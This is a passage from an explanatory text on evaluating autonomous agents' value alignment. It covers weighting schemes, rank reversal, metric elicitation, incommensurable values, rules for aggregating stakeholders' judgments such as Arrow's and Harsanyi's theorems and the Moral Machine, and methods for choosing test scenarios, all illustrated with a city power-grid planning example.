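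An evaluator can also combine rules. A sensible default is to use floors to exclude whatever the law or a stakeholder's firm commitments forbid, and a utility function for the rest. She should then test the combination on cases where the rules disagree, such as B at $35 million against B at $20 million.

### Scales and rank reversal

Take the fourth plan mentioned earlier, which costs $80 million, call it D, and suppose it is otherwise identical to C. Nobody has a reason to build D, but rescaling cost to include it changes the equal-weight results:

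| Plan | Cost score before | Cost score after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| D | not in the set | 0 | not in the set | 0.50 |

C now beats A by 0.75 to 0.50, although A, B and C have not changed. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It happens here because the cost weight used to cover a range of $30 million and now covers $60 million. Keeping the weights equal therefore doubles the value placed on each percentage point of coverage, from $500,000 to $1 million. Anyone whose coverage weight is between one third and one half switches from A to C without changing her mind. The advocate and the operator keep their first choices only because their weights are far outside that range.

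To undo the error, the evaluator has to double the cost weight relative to the coverage weight. The weights become two thirds for cost and one third for coverage, and A and C tie again, at 0.67. She should therefore report the price per percentage point along with the weights, since the price stays the same when the scale changes. For the same reason, asking a stakeholder to rate the importance of cost from 1 to 10 is of little use unless the question states the range of costs.

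Pareto comparison and strict priority do not have this problem, but the worst-score rule has it in a more serious form. Adding D raises C's lowest score to 0.5, above B's 0.4, so C replaces B as the winner. Fixing the ends of the scales in advance prevents such reversals, but the winner still depends on which ends are chosen. B wins if coverage runs from 0 to 100% and cost from 0 to $100 million, but C wins if the cost scale runs to $200 million instead. In a weighted sum, the weights can be adjusted to compensate for a different scale. The worst-score rule has no weights, so whoever sets the ends of the scales also decides how bad a high cost is compared with leaving homes without power.

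### Metric elicitation

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they decide how to score a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced metric elicitation, a method for working out a person's preferred scoring formula by asking her to compare pairs of classifiers. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) extended the method to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness to different groups.

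Suppose the grid agent uses a classifier to flag homes where someone depends on medical equipment. It can miss such homes or flag others needlessly, and it may make more of these errors in one district than in another. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the stakeholder judges a classifier by a cost of this form:

cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups)

The gaps are absolute differences between the groups' error rates. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. The evaluator knows neither λ nor the weights, and finds them in three steps:

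1. She asks about pairs of classifiers that treat all groups identically. The gaps are then zero, so the answers depend only on the error weights.
2. She asks about classifiers that put everyone in one group into the same category. She then knows which group has the higher rate of each error, so the absolute differences become ordinary subtractions and she can work out the gap weights.
3. She searches for λ. For any guess, she can calculate which classifier would be best if the guess were right. She shows the stakeholder the classifiers for two guesses and keeps the part of the range that the answer favours.

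The third step works because the quality of the guesses, as the stakeholder judges them, has a single peak at the true λ. The whole procedure uses binary search, the range-halving method described earlier. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, apart from a factor that depends on the required precision.

Even with that guarantee, a stakeholder may have to answer many questions. At the precision of 0.001 they used in their simulations, their formulas give about 550 comparisons for two categories and two groups, and about 68,000 for five of each. Relaxing the precision to 0.05 reduces the smaller case to about 250. The participants in the heart-transplant study answered about 40.

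The proof also allows the stakeholder to make mistakes, but only when two classifiers have nearly equal costs. A real person sometimes errs on clear cases too. Even the permitted mistakes can make the estimated weights considerably less accurate, because the error in the weights grows with the square root of the noise. Suppose the stakeholder may err whenever two costs differ by less than 0.01, and the questions vary the error rates within a radius of 0.2. Before the theorem's unspecified constant is applied, the noise term is then √(0.01/0.2), or about 0.22, which is large for weights that cannot exceed 1.

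Many of the questions are also strange, because they concern classifiers that do little better than guessing or that give a whole district the same label. The mathematics requires these cases, but a resident's answers about them may not reflect how she would choose between two systems that a utility might really use.

In simulations with 100 randomly generated scoring formulas, the method recovered each formula closely. It then ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost exactly as the true formula did, while standard accuracy measures matched that ranking less well. No people took part, so the simulations tested the search procedure but not whether a stakeholder's values take the assumed form.

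Absolute gaps are one questionable part of that form. They make one gap of 20 percentage points as bad as two gaps of 10, although many people would find the single large gap worse. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) uses squared gaps, which make the large gap twice as bad as the two smaller ones together. Squaring turns the formula into a curve, so the method estimates the curve's slope at several points and reconstructs the curve from those slopes. The paper also proves that no method could work with substantially fewer comparisons. For *k* categories, the number of comparisons grows with *k*² even when fairness is left out.

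The first test with real users was much simpler. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues showed ten people pairs of cancer-diagnosis systems, with bar charts and flow charts of how many patients each system classified correctly. A binary search of about 20 questions estimated how much worse each person considered a missed cancer than a false alarm. The estimates ranged from 1.8 to 31 times as bad. Participants then compared 15 more random pairs. The formula fitted to each person's earlier answers predicted between 73% and 100% of their new ones, with an average of 91%.

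All ten people thought missed cancers were worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which supports asking for comparisons instead of weights. The 91% is harder to interpret because, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, they had no baseline. All ten people gave missed cancers more weight, so a rule as simple as "choose the system that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same answers. The study also left out fairness between groups, so the full procedure remains untested on people.

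*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) suggests that groups of ethicists or other decision-makers could answer the fairness questions. The procedure would then recover their preferred trade-off, which may differ from the one preferred by the households the classifier misses.

### Learning what the values mean

Metric elicitation starts with quantities that a computer can already calculate, such as error rates, but some values have no formula. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore split the task in two. Their program first learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons, such as which of two courses of action is more professional. It then learns how much weight an agent gives each value from what the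 agent does.

They tested the method on simulated firefighters who balance professionalism, meaning good practice and safe use of equipment, against "proximity", meaning saving people at all costs. The program learned what each value means from 10,000 comparisons between courses of action, each labelled with which one served the value better and by how much. It then recovered almost exactly the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values, and predicted over 99% of their preferences. Because the simulated firefighters did follow weighted sums, the result doesn't show whether human firefighters do. Few evaluators could collect 10,000 graded judgments from people.

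A second test simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. They chose routes according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). One driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but predicted 95% of the driver's preferences. It could not separate sustainability from efficiency because faster roads also use less fuel, so many combinations of weights explain the same choices.

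Accurate predictions therefore do not show that the weights are right. Wrong weights would lead to wrong predictions if conditions changed, for example if drivers switched to electric cars and energy use no longer fell with travel time. A grid evaluator has the same problem if every plan with high coverage also survives many faults. She can separate the two weights by asking about invented plans that do well on one measure and badly on the other.

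Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also give an example of how units change the effect of weights. A driver weights efficiency twice as much as sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it scores worse on efficiency, which has the larger weight. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the same weights would favour the city route.

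*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to many people at once. Each person compares courses of action on each value separately and then overall. The program learns one shared meaning for each value, and separate weights for each cluster of people with similar preferences. The method assumes that people nearly agree about what the values mean and differ mainly in how much they care about each. But an operator and an advocate could easily disagree about whether uniform voltages make a grid fair, and the evaluator could then learn very little from a difference in their fairness weights. She can check for such a disagreement by asking both of them which of two plans is fairer before asking which is better.

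### Incommensurable values

Some philosophers deny that money and households' safety have a common scale. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. In their encyclopedia entry on the subject, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) distinguish the claim that values such as liberty and equality may lack a common measure from the claim that options such as two careers may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The second claim is more serious for an evaluator. People often choose between options whose values have no common unit, but if the options themselves are incomparable, there is no correct ranking for her to find.

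The usual argument for incomparability uses a small improvement. Suppose a resident judges neither A nor C to be better, and the evaluator then offers a version of C that costs $49 million instead of $50 million. If A and C were equally good, the cheaper C would be better than A. But the resident may still judge neither better, even though she is sure that the cheaper C is better than the original. No utility function can represent this pattern, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that this is true even of functions that record only the order of the options.

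Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they are still comparable and calls them "on a par". Part of her case is the chaining argument. Suppose a version of C costs $500 million and is plainly worse than A, and its price then falls by a million dollars at a time until it reaches $50 million. One such step seems too small to make two comparable plans incomparable, so C at $50 million must still be comparable with A.

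In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way, in which case the small steps prove nothing. *Parity and Comparability* also disputes Chang's step from small differences to comparability.

The resident may instead hesitate because "better than" is vague. It has no sharp boundary, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from true incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness in value comparisons leaves no room for incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions that conclusion. A simpler possibility is that one plan is better and the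 resident doesn't know which.

An evaluator cannot settle this dispute, but for most purposes she doesn't have to, because all these accounts imply that she should avoid reporting a precise ranking of A and C for this resident. If she gave each plan a range of values and left plans with overlapping ranges unranked, she would also fail to rank C at $49 million above C at $50 million, although the cheaper one is obviously better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof.

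A range of weights works better here. If the resident's coverage weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, A beats C at some weights and loses at others, and the same is true when C costs $49 million. The cheaper C still beats the original C at every weight below 1. This matches the pattern of her judgments, whether the cause is vagueness, ignorance or parity.

Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that people can justifiably choose between incomparable options, even on terms that someone who thinks justified choice requires comparison could accept. If so, an agent that recommends either A or C is not misaligned with this resident, while one that recommends D is, because C gives her the same for less. Over a sequence of choices, however, an agent that considers A and C both acceptable could switch from C at $49 million to A, and later from A to C at $50 million.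 Each switch looks acceptable by itself, but the city ends up paying a million dollars more for the same plan.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) proposes to get round incommensurability by working backwards from an agent's behaviour. He assumes that whatever the agent does is optimal for some weighted sum of costs. A person who accepts the behaviour then implicitly accepts the weights that would make it optimal.

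Consider a self-driving car that brakes when its estimate of the chance of a pedestrian passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more pedestrians but also makes the car brake for more plastic bags. If the designers chose the best threshold by their own standards, the benefit and harm of a tiny change must cancel out, which gives:

cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss = (rise in the share of pedestrians caught / rise in the share of harmless objects braked for) × (number of pedestrians / number of harmless objects)

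Suppose that one object in 100 is a pedestrian, and that a slightly lower threshold would make the car detect one more of every 1,000 pedestrians but brake for 20 more of every 1,000 harmless objects. The ratio is (0.001/0.02) × (1/99), or 1/1,980, so the car behaves as if missing a pedestrian were 1,980 times as bad as braking for a harmless object.

Bontempi recovered such ratios for 20 simulated agents. He also extended the method to speed control, simulating ten driving styles on a 250-kilometre trip that should take four hours. For each style, he calculated how a small increase in speed changes the risks of having an accident and of arriving late, and used the two rates of change to place the styles on a chart from aggressive to careful. The printed formula for the weights mistakenly adds up the hourly ratios instead of dividing one total by the other, so four identical hours of driving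 would make the estimated ratio four times too large.

An evaluator can use this to compare the price an agent implicitly puts on coverage with the price a stakeholder would accept. If an agent follows a weighted sum and recommends A over C, it values a percentage point of coverage at no more than $500,000. The advocate can then object that her own figure is $2 million.

The method fails for agents that don't decide by a weighted sum. If an agent recommends B because of the worst-score rule, there are no weights to find, since no weighted sum favours B. A person's acceptance of an agent is also weak evidence of their values. In one of Bontempi's examples, an Italian driver in Naples accepts the style of a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert, and so implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the designers intended. But she may not know how the car drives, or may have no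 safer car to choose.

Ethics2vec also does not answer Raz's claim that some options have no correct ranking. Bontempi treats criteria as incommensurable partly because they have different units, such as dollars and minutes, but people trade off dollars and minutes all the time. A method that assumes a weighted sum will return weights whether or not Raz is right. Raz also thought that refusing to put a price on some things, such as friendship, is part of what it means to value them. A city that chooses A has in effect refused to pay more than $500,000 per percentage point, but its residents need not agree that this is what their neighbours' safety is worth.

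### What a pairwise choice shows

The same problem affects every comparison the evaluator collects. If A and C are incomparable for a resident and the question forces her to pick one, the evaluator can't infer that she prefers it. Over many repetitions she might choose each about half the time. A probit or Bradley-Terry model would then assign the plans equal utility, even though they are incomparable for her.

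The evaluator can test that conclusion by making one plan clearly cheaper. Suppose the model uses equal weights for the resident and the same noise as for the advocate, σ = 0.2. If C's price falls from $50 million to $35 million, its utility rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the model predicts she will choose it over A 81% of the time. If she still chooses each about half the time, either the model is wrong or her answers are much noisier than σ = 0.2.

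To help separate these explanations, the evaluator also asks the resident to choose between C at $35 million and C at $50 million. The difference in utility is again 0.25, so a model with constant noise must predict the same percentage as before. If she picks the cheaper C every time but remains evenly split between the cheaper C and A, no single level of noise can explain both results. She can judge cost but has difficulty weighing it against coverage.

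This result shows that the evaluator should not treat her even split as a tie, but it cannot show whether the plans are incomparable, on a par or just very hard for her to compare. For this resident, the evaluator can report that C is better than D and leave A and C unranked.

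## Combining the judgments of several stakeholders

The evaluator now has one model of the advocate and one of the operator. Each predicts a single person's choices, and neither contains any information about how much that person should count against the other. But the city can build only one plan, so a single ethical score for the city needs a further rule for combining the two. Three common rules give these results:

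| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate's utility | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.80 | C |
| Operator's utility | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.20 | A |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A and C tie |
| Worst-off (the lower of the two) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 | B |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | B |

Under the sum, a gain for one person makes up for an equal loss to the other. The worst-off rule counts only the result for whoever does worse. The product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, favours plans that leave nobody with very little. Plan B is nobody's first choice and comes last under the sum, but it wins under the other two rules. The evaluator cannot remove this difference by fitting the two models more accurately, because the rules rank the plans differently even when both models are perfect.

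### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid adding up utilities is to use only each person's ranking, as many elections do. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, limits what this can achieve. In its usual form, it concerns two or more people ranking at least three options, and it asks for a rule that meets these conditions:

- for any combination of individual rankings, the rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking;
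- if everyone prefers *P* to *Q*, the group ranks *P* above *Q*;
- the group's ranking of *P* and *Q* depends only on how people rank those two, and not on any other option.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all three are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's, whatever anyone else thinks.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three residents rank the plans C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B. Two of the three prefer C to B, two prefer B to A, and two prefer A to C, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

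The Borda count fails the last condition. With three plans, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. The advocate and the operator rank the plans in opposite orders, so all three plans get two points. If the agent adds Plan D, the $80 million copy of C, the advocate ranks the plans C, D, B, A and the operator ranks them A, B, C, D. A first place is now worth three points, so C gets four points, A and B get three each, and D gets two. C wins because the agent added a plan that both voters consider worse than C. If the agent had instead added a copy of A costing $1 million more, A would have won. This is a practical problem when an autonomous agent proposes the options, because it can change the result of the vote without changing anyone's preferences.

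Some groups can still rank plans consistently despite Arrow's theorem. If each voter's utility is a weighted sum of the same two metrics, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. For any two plans, the voters who prefer one all put more weight on coverage than the voters who prefer the other, so the voter with the middle weight is always in the majority. This guarantee does not hold with three or more metrics. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that ignore how strongly people feel, so a combined score can avoid it by including the strength of preferences, if the evaluator can measure that on a common scale.

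### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that each person ranks both gambles and guaranteed outcomes by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the group ranks them by its own expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

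The theorem counts against the worst-off and product rules. A coin toss between A and C gives the advocate and the operator an expected utility of 0.50 each. Both prefer the toss to Plan B, which gives them 0.42 and 0.48. But if the evaluator applies the worst-off rule to each outcome, the toss scores 0.20 however the coin lands and B scores 0.42, so she would recommend B against the wishes of both stakeholders. If she applies the rule to the expected utilities instead, the toss scores 0.50. The group ranking would then place A and C below B but a toss between them above B, which no ranking by expected utility allows. The product rule has the same problem.

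However, Harsanyi's assumptions are demanding. The utilities in the earlier sections come from choices between plans whose outcomes are certain, so they need not predict how a person would choose between gambles. To use the theorem, the evaluator would have to ask, for example, whether the advocate prefers B for certain to a coin toss between A and C.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group ranks gambles by expected utility. Under the sum, building A, building C and tossing a coin between them all score 1.00, but the toss gives both stakeholders a chance of getting their way, and many people would consider it fairer than choosing A. An evaluator who agrees can reject the sum, but her combined score will then sometimes violate expected utility or override a unanimous preference.

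### Comparing utilities between people

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't specify the weights in the sum, and people's choices cannot determine them. Doubling the advocate's utilities along with her noise changes no prediction about her, but it raises the sums to 1.20 for A, 1.32 for B and 1.80 for C, so C ranks first. Doubling the operator's utilities instead puts A first.

Doubling one person's utilities does not change which plan wins under the product rule, but moving the zero point does. If the evaluator adds 1 to all the advocate's utilities, which also leaves her predicted choices unchanged, A wins with a product of 0.96. Under the worst-off rule, adding just 0.3 to the advocate's utilities is enough to make A win.

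A common solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the grid example, this leaves the winners unchanged. But it assumes that the difference between the best and worst plans matters equally to everyone, even if one person risks losing power to a ventilator and another risks going over budget. People often make such comparisons by looking at what each person stands to lose, for example when a nurse decides which patient to see first. An evaluator who wants to compare utilities needs that information as well as the survey answers.

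### Averaging 1.3 million voters

The most ambitious attempt to combine moral judgments used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about car accidents. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to fit a probit model to each person, with weights for 23 features of each outcome. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model so that a car could choose between outcomes in a split second. They intended the system only for accidents that no technical measure could avoid and no legal rule could resolve.

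Averaging the voters' weights implicitly compares them between people. The model sets the noise at the same level for everyone, so a voter who answers more consistently gets larger weights and has more influence on the average. In the grid example, an advocate with half the operator's noise would count twice as much as the operator, and C would win.

The researchers proved that once there is a single average model, the Borda count and most other common voting rules all accept the option with the highest average score as a winner. Averaging the voters had already removed their disagreement, so this result is not a way around Arrow's theorem. The remaining "votes" are random variations on one average person. If the voters were the advocate and the operator, this person would consider A and C equally good, though neither of them does.

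To test the average model, the researchers compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the results of a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten, so averaging loses little information about how the models would vote. The comparison does not measure how well the models match the people, who had answered only about 14 questions each. In a simulation with ten features, models based on 30 answers per voter picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time. The comparison also does not address LaCroix's objection to treating survey data as moral facts.

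With two options, a Borda vote is the same as a majority vote. The 98.2% figure therefore also means that the average model almost always picks the majority's choice, which is a concern for anyone in a minority.

### How averaging can override a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this problem mathematically. They imagined a population with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same weights, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups' views move further apart. For a minority of 30%, their model implies the following:

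| Share of random comparisons on which the groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 67% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 17% | 13% |

Averaging also rewards people for exaggerating. Suppose 60 residents share the operator's coverage weight of 0.2 and 40 share the advocate's weight of 0.8. The average is 0.44, so A beats C. If the 40 claim a weight of 1, the average rises to 0.52 and C wins. If the 60 respond by claiming a weight of 0, the average falls to 0.40 and A wins again. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always cancel out the minority's answer. In their model, either the two groups never settle on a stable pair of answers or the majority wins every dispute. Residents have reason to exaggerate when the city is about to spend $50 million, while visitors to a website about hypothetical accidents have little.

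Feffer and colleagues also considered two alternatives. The first takes the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes any individual's incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and follows her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40% minority gets its way 40% of the time. Critics object that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. That objection is strong for a single expensive plan, but weaker for an agent that makes a small decision every day, because each group would regularly get its turn.

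The analysis is theoretical, and real groups are less uniform than it assumes, so the percentages are only illustrations. A proportional share is also not always the fairest. Households that depend on medical equipment may make up 2% of the city but have a strong claim to more than 2% of the decisions about power cuts.

### WeBuildAI

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tested a voting procedure with the people its results affected. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff decided which organisation got each donation, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

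The procedure had four steps:

1. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each built models of their own views, by answering pairwise comparisons and by writing a scoring rule. Those who finished the process chose the model that represented them better.
2. For each new donation, every person's model ranked all the possible recipients.
3. A Borda count combined the rankings.
4. A member of staff saw the top 12 recipients, along with how each group had ranked them, and made the final decision.

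Fifteen of the 23 initial participants completed all the individual sessions. For the 14 with test results, the models based on comparisons predicted an average of 83% of new answers, although one predicted only 56%. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so three employees held almost half the votes. Participants favoured the staff because the staff knew the whole operation, but that knowledge doesn't mean the staff had the most at stake.

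The researchers then ran the procedure on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The procedure did better than the staff on these measures of fairness and distance, but it is less clear that voting was responsible. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, and the researchers attribute some of the original inequality to staff remembering the organisations they had used recently. They did not test a single participant's model or a different voting rule on the same donations.

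The people who eat the food had no vote. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them because, according to Lee and colleagues, these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and the non-profit did not have their contact details. Even so, *WeBuildAI* gave its participants more control than most projects of its kind. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that most consulted people about particular settings without letting them make the important design decisions.

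Seeing the separate models was useful in itself because it revealed facts that a combined ranking would have hidden. Lee and colleagues report that staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many did not. One volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

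### Asking a language model for a compromise

Parashar and colleagues tried a much quicker method in their power-grid study. They gave a language model a list of four stakeholders and the metrics each cared about, and asked it to prefer plans that offered a fair compromise. They then deleted cost from the utility operator's concerns and ran the test again. The table shows how many groups named each metric, and how the votes would fall if each group had one vote to divide equally among its concerns:

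| Metric | Groups naming it, before and after | Votes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Coverage of underserved areas | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Cost | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| Resilience | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

When cost was on two stakeholders' lists instead of one, the search settled on much cheaper plans with much lower coverage. Parashar and colleagues explain that cost got more priority in the two-list version because the utility operator also named it.

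This suggests, but does not prove, that the language model counted how many groups named each concern. The deletion changed the stakeholder's values as well as the count, and a fair compromise should change when a stakeholder stops caring about cost. A better test would change only the count, which the evaluator could do by merging the policymaker and the community advocate, who had identical lists of concerns, into one stakeholder representing both. If the language model then favoured cheaper plans, it would be counting entries in the list of stakeholders, and whoever wrote that list could change the result by splitting or merging groups.

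Counting would be a poor way to combine values anyway, because the lists do not show how many people each group represents, how much it cares about each metric or what it stands to lose. The instruction to be fair does not supply this information or specify a rule for combining values. In the small grid example, the worst-off rule supports B and the sum supports a coin toss between A and C, and either could be defended as a fair compromise. Parashar and colleagues had no independent score for the right compromise and no real stakeholders to judge the plans, so their test shows that the procedure responds to the list but not that its compromises are fair.

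### Reporting each stakeholder separately

The evaluator can also report the advocate's and the operator's scores side by side without combining them. An accountable body, such as the city council or a regulator, would then choose and give its reasons. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment to include balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. An elected council has a better claim to do that balancing than an evaluator does.

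Separate results still support some joint conclusions. Both stakeholders prefer C to D, for example, so the evaluator can reject D without comparing the stakeholders' utilities. She can also narrow the question for the council. If the regulator's 85% limit on faults rules out C, the choice is between A and B. Moving from A to B raises the advocate's utility by 0.22 and lowers the operator's by 0.32, so B has the higher weighted sum only if the advocate's utility counts more than about 1.45 times as much as the operator's. The council may find it easier to ask whether backup power for another 24% of underserved households is worth $15 million, but with either question it knows that it is weighing one stakeholder's interests against the other's.

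This is the better default for a single large decision, but someone still has to choose which stakeholders appear in the report. Nobody can read 1.3 million separate results, so the evaluator has to group people, and a group's average can hide a minority within it. An elected council may also neglect the same minority that a vote among residents would.

Reporting judgments separately also doesn't give stakeholders any new options. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation. Residents who can only rank plans A, B and C, for instance, cannot say they want C with the cost shared differently. The evaluator should therefore report residents' objections to the plans as well as their rankings.

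A council that can vote on a single battery plan still cannot vote every time an agent reroutes power during a storm, so it has to tell the agent in advance how to trade one group's interests against another's. Those instructions are a rule for combining judgments, so Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems apply to them too.

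## Choosing which scenarios to test

Once the evaluator has a model of the advocate's values, she can score any outcome the agent produces, but she cannot test the agent in every situation. In the 30-point grid study by Parashar and colleagues, a scenario consists of 40 numbers, and the 20 yes-or-no entries alone allow more than a million combinations. Even if the other 20 numbers had only two settings each, there would be about a trillion scenarios, and a simulator that took one second per run would need roughly 35,000 years to run them all. Human judgments are even scarcer, because people will answer only so many questions.

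Random testing is the simplest way to sample so many possibilities, and it works well when problems are common. If an agent neglects a poor district in one out of ten scenarios, 100 random tests will almost certainly reveal it, but if the problem occurs in only one out of a thousand, they will miss it about 90% of the time. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use earlier results to choose which scenarios to test next.

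### Searching for dilemmas

Engineers who test aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars use adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for the most likely way a system could fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents it as a black-box method, so the tester does not need to know how the agent works inside. A search program chooses what happens around the agent at each moment, learns by trial and error which sequences of events lead to a failure, and gives priority to the likelier ones. For example, a failure that requires two independent events, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 0.01, so it would rank below a failure that requires one event with a probability of 0.05. Likelihood matters because, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* explains, developers often cannot eliminate every failure in an unpredictable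 environment.

Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, proposed searching for dilemmas in the same way. The tester writes a set of ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans", and the agent is in a dilemma if every available action breaks at least one of them. The search then looks for the most likely paths to a dilemma.

The aim is to avoid dilemmas instead of solving them. Suppose a grid agent must never cut power to a hospital and never overload a line. In a storm, one line fails while the hospital's battery is nearly empty, and the remaining line cannot carry the full load. By then the agent has to break a rule, but if the search finds this sequence of events during testing, the developers can make the agent charge the battery before storms.

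The definition of a dilemma is both too broad and too narrow. A car that must either cross a solid white line or hit a pedestrian counts as facing a dilemma, although the right choice is obvious. The choice between Plans A and B does not count because both comply with the regulator's limit on faults, even though the advocate and the operator disagree about it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs well-defined rules for each context and simulators built for ethical decisions, and that it ignores the later effects of the agent's immediate choice.

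Adaptive stress testing also has a general weakness. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find failures the system could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. If a pedestrian steps out a metre in front of a fast car, the tester learns little from the crash about how well the car drives.

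### Letting stakeholders change the pass criteria

In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a framework that lets stakeholders correct the test. It starts with an ethical model, which assigns values to actions or their effects. One program uses the model to generate test cases, and another checks whether the agent's behaviour passes. Stakeholders then look at a selection of passes and failures and point out verdicts they disagree with. A learning program adjusts the model to fit these objections, and the cycle repeats until the stakeholders have no more. The agent may still fail many tests at that point, but the stakeholders agree that those are failures.

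In the main example, an autonomous vehicle meets an ambulance. Failing to give way has a value of −1, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The vehicle passes if the value of its action is no more than a small amount ε below that of the best available action. If it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging a car, its action has a value of −1 and the best alternative −0.5, so it fails if ε is less than 0.5. If it could give way only by hitting a person, blocking the ambulance is the best available action, so it passes. Because the rule compares the vehicle's action with the available alternatives, the vehicle does not fail for causing unavoidable harm.

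The values in this example come from a deontological model, which evaluates actions directly. Akintunde and colleagues also describe a consequentialist version, which adds up the effects on everyone involved, and a virtue ethics version, which measures how closely the agent behaves like an exemplary "robotic saint". Each stakeholder can train a separate model and use the disputed cases to negotiate with others. Akintunde and colleagues particularly want to help people who have little say in how a system is designed.

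The framework is a proposal and had not yet been tried on a working system. Its success would depend on which of the model's verdicts the stakeholders see. If the selected scenarios never include an ambulance at night, a resident cannot object to the model's verdict on that case, and the process will end without correcting it.

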